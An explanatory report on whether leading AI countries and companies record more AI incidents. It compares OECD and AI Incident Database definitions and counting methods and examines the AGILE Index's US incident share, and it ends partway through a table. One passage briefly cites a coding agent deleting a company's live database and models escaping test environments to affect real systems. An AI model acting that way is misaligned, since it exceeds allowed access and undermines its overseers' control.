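# Do Leading AI Countries and Companies Have More AI Incidents? The Evidence and the Problem of Measuring It

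## What is an AI incident, and what would an incident rate measure?

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence system led to harm. Examples include a self-driving car killing a pedestrian and a facial recognition system leading to the arrest of an innocent person. Both are from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of submitted reports that human editors review. Its main counterpart, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), automatically identifies incidents in news articles. In comparisons between countries, the United States has far more recorded incidents than other countries. It also leads in building AI, and some reports link the two.

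Whether the link between AI leadership and incidents holds depends on what a database entry represents. A recorded incident is one listed in a database or official register, and many incidents are never listed. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that the monitor probably holds only a subset of incidents worldwide. The people who keep these records also disagree about what belongs in them. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025.

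### Incidents, hazards and near misses

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definition of an AI incident: "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of four kinds of harm. These are injury or other damage to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. The definition is broad, counting psychological harm as damage to health and a company's financial loss as harm to property. A system can cause an incident before anyone uses it, for instance if its training infringes copyright.

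An AI hazard is a similar event that has not caused harm but plausibly could. The OECD therefore classifies a near miss as a hazard, not an incident. A serious AI incident is one that causes a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, or a serious form of the other harms. Perset and Aranda also define an AI disaster as a serious incident that disrupts a whole community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. They leave each jurisdiction to define "serious", so legal reporting thresholds vary.

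The AIID uses a different definition. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system played an important part. This includes near misses, at least when something outside the system prevented the harm. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts as an incident, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually doesn't. The definition also includes allegations, because the editors record what public sources claim without ruling on whether it is true.

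To decide whether AI played a large enough part, the editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They classify risks that have not yet produced an event separately, as issues. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes the backlog of reports of such risks that had built up in the review queue because they did not fit the definition of an incident.

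Aviation uses "incident" differently again. An accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an incident is an event that substantially raised the risk of one, according to the AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident”*. A small cockpit fire that the crew puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns them.

These choices change the totals a good deal. In an older classification of 100 entries in the AI Incident Database, 41 had caused harm, 15 were near misses, and 44 were unclear. Counting only confirmed harm would exclude 59 of the 100 entries.

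### One school bus, several answers

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an event that definitions of an AI incident classify differently. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty driverless car operated by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, came from the opposite direction and stopped, as Texas law requires. The car then sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash, and five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop.

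Under the OECD's wording, the pass probably isn't an AI incident. The car hit nobody and damaged nothing, so the pass was at most a near miss, which makes it a hazard. The car did break the law, but the OECD's list includes only breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, and it is hard to count a traffic code among them.

The OECD's own monitor has applied a looser standard to earlier passes of the same kind. Its December 2025 entry, *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny* (2025), is labelled "AI incident", although no injuries had occurred, according to one of the machine-written notes beneath it. The labels are also inconsistent. The same entry includes news of a man hiding in the boot of a Waymo car, which the software classed as an incident based on several Chinese-language articles and as a hazard based on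 an English one.

The Austin pass probably counts as an incident under the AIID's rules. Atherton and McGregor list unsafe manoeuvres by automated cars among the events that ordinarily qualify. The agent's mistake does not rule it out, since what they call an AI system can include the human operators around the software. But the pass might not add to the total, because the editors can file an event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm as a "variant" of an existing incident. The AIID's *Incident 1300* already covers at least 19 earlier passes in Texas as a single entry. In the AIM, one pass in Atlanta shares an entry with unrelated complaints about noise in San Francisco, under the heading *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Community Disruption and Safety Incidents in the US* (2025). The same manoeuvre can therefore count as no incident, one incident, or part of an incident that covers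 many others.

### Counts, rates and severity

A count gives only the number of events. At the start of December 2026, the OECD put the AIM's total at about 19,533 incidents and hazards combined. An incident rate divides the number of incidents by a stated measure of exposure. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) defines exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". It can be measured in users, conversations or miles driven. Aviation has used such rates for decades. According to the AIID, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

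Some denominators don't give a useful rate. The OECD also reports that AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that share would fall if journalists wrote more stories about AI companies' stock prices, even if nobody were any safer.

Mengesha and colleagues propose that anyone estimating a rate should first specify who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count, and over what period. For example, they ask in how many conversations per calendar year a chatbot encourages self-harm, or fails to discourage it, when a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For some harms, exposure can't be measured. Cyberattackers do not disclose how often they try, so Mengesha and colleagues decline to classify the trend.

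An incident count does not measure severity. Atherton and McGregor deliberately set a low threshold, so a court filing that somebody later corrected can add one to the count, just as a death can. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes a car that came to rest on a teenage passenger's foot in Scottsdale, Arizona, and sent the passenger to hospital with moderate injuries. That is plainly an incident under both the OECD's and the AIID's definitions, but whether it is a serious one depends on who defines "serious". A country could have a low rate of incidents and a high rate of deaths, or the reverse, and the total number of incidents would not show it. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, accordingly treat severity as a detail to report about each harm, separate from whether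 an incident took place.

### Three factors behind every recorded count

Raw counts from any source, Mengesha and colleagues point out, mix up how widely people use AI, how often that use does harm, and how readily anyone observes and reports the harm. As arithmetic:

**recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × recording probability**

Exposure is the amount of opportunity for harm, such as the number of people using a system. The true incident rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure, which is usually what people mean when they ask whether one country's AI is more dangerous than another's. Recording probability is the chance that an incident is recorded in a given database or register. It depends on the database as well as the country, since the same event may be almost certain to appear in one database and very unlikely to appear in another.

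Of the three, recording probability is the easiest to forget, and it varies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) says that public excitement about AI brings more reports to the AIID, while familiarity makes each failure less newsworthy, and that under-reporting probably far outweighs over-reporting. It also says that companies which invest more in detection find more violations, so a careful company can look worse than a careless one. According to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, slow harms such as growing dependency rarely produce an event that anyone could report. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) puts the lag between event and report at days to months, which makes the latest period look safer than it was.

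The following figures are invented, to show how the factors combine.

| Invented example | Country A | Country B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 10 million | 10 |
| Harms per million users | 2 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Harms that happen | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| Share of harms recorded | one half | one fifth | 2.5 |
| Recorded incidents | 100 | 10 | 10 |

Country A has ten times as many incident records as Country B, but the average user in B faces two and a half times the risk of harm.

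Dividing the number of records by the number of users adjusts for exposure. In this example, both countries then have one record per million users, because A's fuller recording exactly offsets its lower rate of harm. Real figures would not cancel out so neatly, but adjusting for exposure alone would still leave the difference in recording uncorrected, and the result may look more trustworthy than it is.

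The identity is true by definition if each record stands for one harm, but often it doesn't. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for chatbot conversations about self-harm in 2025, they found 12 entries, which by their assessment represented between 10,014 and 110,025 separate harms. Almost all of these harms came from two entries that summarised a problem across many users. Duplicates, which they found to be common in the AIM, have the opposite effect because they count the same harm more than once.

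Their study also provides real data to which the identity can be roughly applied. They estimate that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Conversations in which the chatbot responded harmfully rose by two thirds, from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%. Matching entries in the AIID rose from two to 12, so the database alone would wrongly suggest that the rate of harm had risen. That sixfold rise is the product of three times the exposure, a little over half the harm per conversation, and about 3.6 times as many entries per harmful conversation.

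The estimates are shaky, since they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and Mengesha and colleagues' own model gives only a 59% chance that exposure rose while harm per conversation fell. But they have an advantage over comparisons between countries, whose newspapers, courts and reporting rules differ. When an analyst compares one place with itself a year earlier, any bias that stays constant cancels out.

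### Companies and countries

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A leading AI country ranks high on measures of AI development, such as models built, computing power and investment. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all American, so it is easy to mistake a claim about the companies for a claim about the country.

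However, a company's AI systems can cause harm outside its home country. Mengesha and colleagues use a figure of about 18% for the US share of ChatGPT's users. If ChatGPT did harm at the same rate everywhere, more than four in five of its incidents would happen abroad, and a dangerous model from California would raise the true number of incidents far more in other countries than in the United States. Conversely, the United States could have a high incident rate even if its frontier developers' systems caused no incidents, because a country's incidents come from whoever uses AI there, including police forces, hospitals, employers and fraudsters, and many of them rely on systems that no frontier developer built.

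Even a single company's total can combine very different kinds of incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. But Alphabet owns both Waymo and Google, so its total can include a robotaxi passing a school bus and a chatbot giving bad advice. The counts also aren't adjusted for how much each company's products are used, and ChatGPT alone had roughly 850 million weekly users in December 2025.

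## Where does the claim that leading AI countries have more incidents come from?

One prominent source of the claim is the AI Governance International Evaluation Index, or AGILE Index, which compares how well countries govern AI. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who has sat on the United Nations' advisory body on AI, leads the Beijing team behind it. Outside China, the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (October 2025) presented the index as the latest of several that assess AI governance.

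Part of the claim began as an assumption, before there were any figures. In *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2024) start from the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development". They argue that too little governance lets AI development run out of control and harm society, while too much hinders innovation. They also assume, without measuring it, that as development rises, "new issues and risks will emerge".

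### How the index scores incidents

The 2024 edition rates 14 countries: the G7 members, Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Each gets a score on four "pillars": its AI development, the environment in which it governs AI, its governance instruments (such as laws, strategies and standards), and how effective its governance is. Incidents fall under the environment pillar, in a dimension called "AI Risk Exposure". Its only indicator is the number of AI-related risk cases or incidents, together with the ratio of that number to gross domestic product (GDP). The name is confusing because "exposure" here means how many incidents databases list for a country, not how many people use AI there or how much they use it.

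Zeng and colleagues convert the total and the GDP ratio to a common scale and average them, so a country with 5 for its total and 3 for its ratio gets 4. In its simplest form, the conversion is:

**score = 50 + 25 × (country's figure − average of all countries) ÷ standard deviation**

Scores cannot go below 0 or above 100. Because incidents count against a country, the team subtracts the result from 100. They then average this incident score with a score for general readiness to govern, which draws on World Bank governance ratings and progress towards the UN's development goals. Each pillar makes up a quarter of the overall index, so incidents make up an eighth.

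Half of the resulting indicator is a raw total of incidents, on which a big country will usually look worse than a small one. The other half treats the size of the economy as if it measured the opportunity for harm. This may not matter much for the index's own purpose. Zeng and colleagues use incidents to gauge how urgently a country needs governance, and a thousand incidents put pressure on a government whether the country's AI is unusually dangerous or just widely used. But because the indicator doesn't distinguish between those two cases, it can't show whether leading in AI makes a country's AI more harmful.

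### The 67% figure

The 2024 edition takes its yearly figures from the AIM. They show 4,409 incidents in 2023, which is 12.8 times the 2022 figure and 61% of everything the monitor had recorded up to then. These figures include hazards, which Zeng and colleagues do not separate out. The number of records rose in all 14 countries, by a factor of between four and more than 70. AI is unlikely to have done 70 times as much harm in any country as it had a year earlier. A country with one record in 2022 would need only 70 in 2023 for a 70-fold rise, and the arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 had brought many new users and a lot of press coverage.

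Zeng and colleagues used other databases to compare countries. In those databases, the United States accounted for 67% of the events involving the 14 countries, China for 9.3% and the United Kingdom for 6.5%. They write that the gap needs further investigation, "particularly considering its leading role in AI development", but they don't say that the United States' role causes the gap. They come closer to a general claim elsewhere in the report, where they describe the United States, China and the United Kingdom as more advanced in AI development and under much heavier governance pressure than the other countries.

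The edition contains enough data for a rough check. An appendix illustrates the scoring method with the number of important machine learning systems each of the 14 countries had built. The table shows those numbers beside the incident shares.

| Country | Share of incidents | Important AI systems | Share of systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 67.0% | 255 | 57% |
| China | 9.3% | 44 | 10% |
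| United Kingdom | 6.5% | 54 | 12% |
| India | 3.7% | 3 | 0.7% |
| Canada | 3.5% | 48 | 11% |
| Germany | 2.6% | 17 | 4% |
| Russia | 2.4% | 1 | 0.2% |
| Brazil | 1.7% | 0 | 0% |
| France | 1.3% | 16 | 4% |
| Japan | 1.2% | 2 | 0.4% |
| Italy | 0.4% | 4 | 0.9% |
| Singapore | 0.3% | 6 | 1% |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.2% | 0 | 0% |
| South Africa | 0.1% | 0 | 0% |

The rank correlation between the two orderings is about 0.74, or 0.67 without the United States. A value of 1 would mean they matched exactly, and a value around 0 that they were unrelated. So in this small group, countries that build more AI tend to have more recorded incidents.

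The exceptions suggest that the number of incidents in a country depends on more than how much AI it builds. India, Russia and Brazil together have nearly 8% of the incidents but under 1% of the systems. Canada has built almost as many systems as the United Kingdom but has about half as many incidents. India and Brazil have very large populations who can use AI built elsewhere, so their high share of incidents is roughly what one would expect if incidents followed use more than development. It could also reflect which incidents the databases pick up. Fourteen countries, one of them a huge outlier, are too few to show which explanation is right.

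### Most records had no country

In the 2024 edition, Zeng and colleagues report that the 14 countries accounted for 1,681 of the AIM's incidents in 2023, or 83% of those with an identified origin. That means about 2,025 incidents had an identified origin (1,681 ÷ 0.83), or 46% of the year's 4,409. More than half of the records were therefore not counted toward any country, which limits what any national comparison can show.

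The shares would still be right if the missing records had the same mix of countries as the rest, but nothing in the edition shows that they do. An incident involving a well-known American company could well be easier to assign to a country than an anonymous deepfake that circulated in several countries at once. If so, the American share would be too high.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the 67% figure only to "other" incident databases and don't say what period it covers. They list three sources for the incident indicator besides the AIM: the AIID, AIAAIC (a repository of AI incidents and controversies), and an observatory called AI Governance Online. The 14 national shares add up to 100%, allowing for rounding, so the total excludes incidents in the rest of the world.

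### From 67% to 31% to 27%

The next edition, apparently the latest, is *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025). It widens the comparison to 40 countries and reports a much lower American share of all incidents, at 31% in 2023 and 27% in 2024. Incidents in the United States rose by 80% between those years, compared with 104% overall.

The American shares in the two editions, 67% and 31%, can't be compared directly because they are percentages of different totals, so they don't show that the share halved. The 67% is a share of incidents involving 14 countries in databases other than the AIM. The 31% is a share of the AIM's worldwide total, which appears to include the many records with no country attached.

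The AIM's figures can be roughly compared with the 67%. If the United States had 31% of the 4,409 records in 2023, it had about 1,370, or 81% of the 1,681 that came from the 14 countries. The 2025 edition implies a lower 2023 total of about 3,850, which would lower the share to 71%. Either way, the American share among those 14 countries was probably at least as high in the AIM as in the other databases. The calculation is rough because it combines figures that the team collected more than a year apart.

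The fall from 31% to 27% is a real but small change within one series. The number of American records still rose a great deal, but other countries' records rose faster, to 2.1 times their 2023 level. People elsewhere may have been catching up in their use of AI, or the monitor may have been detecting more of the incidents there.

The 2025 edition also shows that which country leads in AI depends on the measure. The United States dominates in supercomputing, data centres and private investment. But by the edition's count, China holds 65% of the generative AI patents granted between 1997 and 2023, and the United States about 12%. China had under a tenth of the incidents in the 14-country comparison, despite leading in patents.

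### Do richer countries have more incidents?

Zeng and colleagues also conclude that middle-income countries benefit from "lower AI risk exposure" than high-income countries, and link this to their slightly higher average score on the environment pillar (72 points, compared with 71).

A one-point gap is very small, and the pillar doesn't measure incidents alone. It averages the incident score with a score for general readiness to govern, on which most of the high-income countries do better. To finish a point behind on the average, high-income countries must therefore do worse on incidents. If they were 20 points ahead on readiness, for instance, they would have to be 22 points behind on incidents. So Zeng and colleagues may well be right that richer countries have more recorded incidents by the index's measure, but the pillar averages don't show how large the difference is. In the 2024 edition,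 the high-income group led on the same pillar by 65 to 55, but the comparison group then was only Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

The contrast between leading AI countries and the rest also faded. In 2024 the United States, China and the United Kingdom stood out for high overall scores and a poor governance environment. In 2025 Zeng and colleagues put the same three, with Singapore, in a group of "All-round Leaders" that score highly and evenly on all four pillars. Some of this change may come from the larger set of countries and the new readiness data, since each country's score depends on how the others do. The United States lost first place to China, but the team attributes that mainly to a looser US approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of a presidential order on AI safety.

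### Three readings of the claim

"Leading AI countries have more incidents" can be a statement about totals, about rates, or about how serious or new the incidents are.

The AGILE data give totals of recorded incidents. The United States has far more than any of the other 13 countries in the 2024 edition, and it also has a large share of the worldwide total in the 2025 edition. The evidence is weaker for leading AI countries in general, since India ranks above Canada. The actual number of incidents could also be distributed differently from the recorded ones.

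If the claim is about rates, it means that a given amount of AI use does more harm in a leading country than elsewhere. The AGILE figures don't measure that. The closest figure is the ratio of incidents to GDP, which can easily mislead. If two countries have equally large economies, equally complete records and the same rate of harm per user, but one has twice as many AI users, that country will have twice as many incidents per dollar of GDP even though its AI is no more dangerous.

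The remaining possibility is that countries at the frontier suffer worse harms, or meet new kinds of harm first. This is closest to the AGILE premise that development brings "new issues and risks", and it is plausible, because a new type of failure has to happen first wherever someone is trying out the new system. But an incident count can't test this, because a new kind of failure adds one to the total, the same as a repeat of an old one. The 2025 edition sorts the AIM's incidents by topic, though only for the world as a whole, and finds that safety and security, human rights and data governance account for half of them. Testing the idea would take something like a comparison of deaths, or a record of where each new type of incident first appeared.

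The index's premise is about new risks, but its evidence is total incident counts. A real American lead in recorded incidents therefore wouldn't prove the premise, which could still be right even if the lead came entirely from wider use and better records.

### What later reports did with the claim

Two other reports involving Zeng use the AIM's data, and neither repeats the claim about the United States in its account of incidents. The *Global Index for AI Safety* (February 2025), published between the two AGILE editions, applies the AGILE framework to safety in 40 countries. Incidents still lower a country's score, but the report's main finding about countries is that developed ones are generally better prepared. The United States ranks first overall, with 76 points out of 100, followed by the United Kingdom and China.

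The AIM's worldwide totals bear on the idea that incidents rise with AI development. It had 441 records for 2019, 376 for 2020, 405 for 2021 and 366 for 2022. The total then jumped to 3,902 in 2023 and 7,979 in 2024, even though the 2024 data stopped in October. But AI development had sped up well before then, with growth in generative AI patents accelerating markedly after 2018, according to the 2025 AGILE edition. Recorded incidents stayed roughly flat for several years during this acceleration and jumped only after chatbots had reached the general public. That timing fits wider use and greater attention better than it fits development alone.

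In November 2026 the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) changed the claim more substantially. Zeng co-led the report with Qiao Qian of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The report rates 24 countries on how ready they are to govern frontier AI, but doesn't break down its incident statistics by country. It still links development to risk, but now claims that risks grow and take new forms over time, as models become more capable and more people adopt them. Its examples include a coding agent that deleted a company's live database in July 2025, and models at OpenAI and Anthropic that got beyond their test environments and affected real systems. Cases like these are the right kind of evidence for the reading about new kinds of harm, but a handful of them can't show how countries compare.

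The World Internet Conference report also gives new totals from the AIM: about 2,700 incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. According to a footnote, coverage, reporting biases and changes in collection methods can affect these totals, and growth in records is not the same as growth in actual incidents.

The figure for 2024 supports the warning, since it is about a third of the 7,979 that the *Global Index for AI Safety* had taken from the same monitor for that year. The American share of 27% dates from when the totals were higher, and it may no longer be accurate after the revision.

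## How do the public databases find and count incidents?

The AIM's total for 2024 fell from 7,979 to about 2,700, probably because of a change of software. Both figures cover the same year, so events in 2024 can't explain the difference. Every public database has its own procedure for turning news stories into entries, and a new procedure can evidently change a total by a factor of three.

### From news story to AIM entry

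The AIM takes its news from Event Registry, a platform that collects articles from around the world and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The OECD says the platform processes over 150,000 articles a day, but when it launched the monitor it gave figures of 150,000 sources and more than a million stories a day, so the actual volume is unclear. The AIM then processes only events with an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning", "self-driving car" or "facial recognition". A story about a bank that refuses loans in certain districts won't be considered unless something in it triggers one of those tags.

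Two language models from OpenAI then sort the events. The smaller one, GPT-4o mini, reads a short summary of each event and discards those that seem unrelated to harm. The larger one, GPT-4o, labels each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The software then classifies the individual articles in the same way, and the event takes the majority label. If the summary points to an incident but two of the three articles point to a hazard, the event is classified as a hazard.

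Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in the type of harm, the severity, the country and other details. It works from three articles, each from a different outlet, chosen by how high the outlet ranks in its own country. Finally, the software checks for duplicates by finding the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

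About 1,000 AI events a day go into this process. The OECD's method page gives two figures for how many entries come out, around 10 a day and around 30. The running total grew by about 23 entries a day between 9 May 2026, when it was about 14,783 according to the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, and 5 December, when it was about 19,660 according to a later version of the OECD page.

The software does not always follow the OECD's definitions. In one December entry, a scammer used AI-generated pictures to try to get money from an 81-year-old man in Taiwan. Bank staff and police stepped in before he lost any. This near miss is a hazard under the OECD's definition, but the software classified it as an incident.

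Many of the hazards are not events in the ordinary sense. Eleven of the 17 most recent entries on 5 December were hazards, including a speech by the head of MI6, a warning about human extinction from the investor Jaan Tallinn, and Elon Musk's plans for self-driving Teslas. In November the OECD monitor also listed a forecast that Germany would lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. In May the OECD described the AIM as a monitor of incidents and hazards "from public sources", but by November it was calling it a "media discourse monitor", which describes entries like these better.

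The AIM also counts some events more than once. On 4 December it gained two entries for the same fall in the price of Bitcoin. Some duplication is systematic, because the software adds new articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Lawsuits, official investigations and long magazine features usually appear long after those four days, so a harm that stays in the news for a year can produce several entries.

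### What changes of method did to the AIM's history

The procedure above dates from November 2024. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the earlier one, which analyzed single sentences from English-language articles. The software looked for pairs of names, such as Tesla and Autopilot, and a model trained on examples estimated whether the sentence described an AI incident involving both. The procedure defined AI so broadly that even a simple statistical credit score counted, and its definition of an incident or hazard included "deviations from expected performance".

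The OECD reports that the old model had a precision of 89% (the share of flagged sentences that described an incident) and a recall of 90% (the share of real incidents that it flagged). These figures probably overstate its accuracy in practice. The developers tested it on a set that mixed incidents with similar-looking sentences, but incidents are rare in the daily news. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 events are incidents. A model that catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 2% of the other 980 will also add about 20 false entries, so more than half of its entries will be wrong. A separate model that labelled the type of harm had a precision and recall of only 57%.

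In *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence*, Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues (2024), who helped build the monitor, describe it as it was under the old method. By the end of August 2024, the monitor held 12,883 incidents and hazards from 70,612 articles. One of their examples, a story about Apple developing an "AI personality" to replace Siri, would probably not qualify as an incident or a hazard under the current definitions.

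The OECD is now running the older entries through the new software, which has removed many of them. The monitor had 12,883 entries in August 2024, and adding the roughly 4,600 for 2025 gives almost 17,500, but the total in May 2026 was only 14,783. At least 2,700 older entries had therefore disappeared, and probably many more, because this sum leaves out entries added in late 2024 and early 2026.

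Figures from before and after the revision aren't comparable. The old count for 2023 was 3,902 and the new count for 2024 is about 2,700, an apparent fall of 31%, but the AIID's count rose by more than half between the same two years. Comparisons between countries have a similar problem, because the old software worked from English articles and the new software handles many languages. A country whose press doesn't publish in English could gain records just because the software changed.

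The AIM may also have since added a category called "Beneficial Use", meaning AI that prevents harm from something else. It publishes a machine-written explanation with each entry, and by November 2026 the software was ruling out "Beneficial Use" in many of them. The explanations from early May don't seem to mention the category. In May the software classed Ukraine's use of AI gun turrets against attacking drones as an incident, but a similar case might not count as one under the new category.

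### How the AIID adds an entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to submit and review reports. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and the advice on its *About* page is to submit when in doubt. Mengesha and colleagues found that most contributors come across an article and send it in, though some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press. Editors then check whether the event meets the database's definition. If the event already has an entry, they attach the new report to it.

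Mengesha and colleagues found in 2026 that 5,866 submissions had produced 1,460 incidents, about four reports per incident. Because a person does the matching, there is no four-day limit, and an article about a court case can be added to an entry that is several years old. The editors sometimes make the opposite error from the AIM and group several closely related events under one title when the press has treated them as one story.

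The AIID's site lists only two incident editors, and one of them, Daniel Atherton, has contributed 902 new incidents. In May 2024 he had contributed 149 out of 657, according to Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. Since then the database has grown by about 800 incidents and Atherton's tally by about 750, so he accounts for roughly nine in ten of the additions. Other people may have found some of these stories first. Even so, the AIID's growth must depend partly on how much time its lead editor has, and a rise from one year to the next could reflect more editing as well as more harm.

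The range of sources is also narrow. Agarwal and Nene list the eight outlets that had supplied the most reports by May 2024, all of which publish in English. *The Guardian* came first with 143 reports, followed by *The Verge* and *The New York Times*.

Counts for past years can still change, because contributors can submit old events at any time. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), which republishes the AIID's yearly figures, warns that its figures may therefore differ from the latest ones in the database.

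### AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

The AIAAIC repository also takes submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It had 905 entries in May 2024, when the AIID had 657. Its scope is wider because it covers controversies as well as incidents. Agarwal and Nene point out that some of its entries may not count as incidents under other definitions, such as Adobe training an image generator on competitors' pictures, or scientific journals publishing papers with AI-written introductions. AIAAIC also recorded countries, which the AIID did not do at the time, and it listed the United States alone for 46.9% of its entries.

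MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AIID and uses a language model to sort the reports by cause, type of risk, severity and other features. By its count, about half of the incidents were intentional, and only 2% happened before the system was in use. The most common purpose of the AI systems involved was making deepfake videos. MIT says the model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. The model still makes mistakes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, but it writes a short justification for each decision so that people can investigate them.

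The tracker uses the AIID's reports, so it has the same gaps. A pattern that appears in both is therefore one finding, not two. The other databases are not fully independent either. AIAAIC is credited with submitting 25 of the AIID's incidents, and Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the AIM draw on largely overlapping sources.

### Why the totals differ so much

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) uses the AIID for the yearly counts in its AI Index. HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reports 233 incidents for 2024, a rise of 56.4%, which implies 149 for 2023. *Responsible AI* (2026) reports 362 for 2025. The AIM figures below come from the *Global Index for AI Safety* for the old method and the World Internet Conference's report for the revised method.

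| Year | AIID incidents | AIM incidents and hazards, old method | AIM incidents and hazards, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | 3,902 | no figure |
| 2024 | 233 | 7,979 (to October) | about 2,700 |
| 2025 | 362 | no figure | about 4,600 |

The AIM's old count for 2024 was 34 times the AIID's, and its revised count is still about 12 times as high. The AIM adds nearly as many incidents in a month as the AIID does in a year. Stanford HAI puts the AIM's recent average at 326 incidents a month, and the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* gives a similar figure for 2025.

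The AIM has more entries than the AIID partly because it includes hazards as well as incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two databases, the AIM had 14,530 entries and the AIID had 1,460, but 5,312 of the AIM's entries were hazards. Excluding those reduces the ratio from about 10:1 to about 6:1. This overcorrects slightly, because the AIID includes some near misses that would count as hazards in the AIM.

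Grouping explains more of the difference, as Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm shows. They found 77 matching entries for 2025 in the AIM and 12 in the AIID, again a ratio of about six. But most of the AIM's entries were duplicates or general articles about the problem. After removing those, they had only three individual cases from the AIM. The AIID's 12 entries were six individual cases, three safety tests and three general reports.

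On this topic, the database with six times as many entries contained half as many individual cases. But this is a single, heavily reported topic with a lot of follow-up coverage, and the AIM may do better on harms that get only one short article.

Automation probably accounts for much of the rest. Software can go through 1,000 events a day in many languages, and it picks up small local stories that volunteers might never see. In May 2026, for instance, the AIM recorded an investment scam that cost a retired woman in Antalya, Turkey, 700,000 lira. Stanford HAI says the AIID's manual process produces better records but is slower and biased towards English-language media and high-profile incidents. Stanford HAI still prefers the AIID as its main source because the records are more stable.

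The two databases differ less in growth than in totals. Between 2024 and 2025, the AIID's count rose by 55% and the AIM's revised count by about 70%. This is some evidence that the number of reported harms rose, though greater press interest would also raise both counts. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* cautions that a single product can generate many records in either database, so the counts don't measure the number of separate failures.

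### Six filters between a harm and a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public database as a funnel with six filters. Someone must be able to detect the harm (detection) and recognise that AI caused it (attribution). A record of it has to exist and survive (recording), and has to reach someone who reports it (disclosure). The database must then pick up the report (capture), and the event must fit the database's definition (scope). Recording probability is the product of all six:

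**recording probability = detection × attribution × recording × disclosure × capture × scope**

Each term is the share of harms that pass that filter, out of those that passed the earlier ones. Because the terms multiply, moderate differences at each filter lead to large differences in the chance of being recorded. A harm with a 90% chance of passing each filter has a 53% chance of being in the database, while one with a 50% chance at each filter has a 1.6% chance.

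The table follows one real harm and one hypothetical harm through the funnel. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced antisemitic posts and praised Hitler, as Stanford HAI recounts. In the hypothetical case, from Mengesha and colleagues, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country penalises people who live in certain postcodes.

| Filter | Grok's posts | The credit score |
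|---|---|---|
| Detection | Users saw the posts immediately | Each applicant sees only their own refusal, so the pattern is hidden |
| Attribution | The posts came from a chatbot | Applicants may not know that software made the decision |
| Recording | Screenshots spread within hours and outlasted the posts | The lender has the data, but nobody analyses it by postcode |
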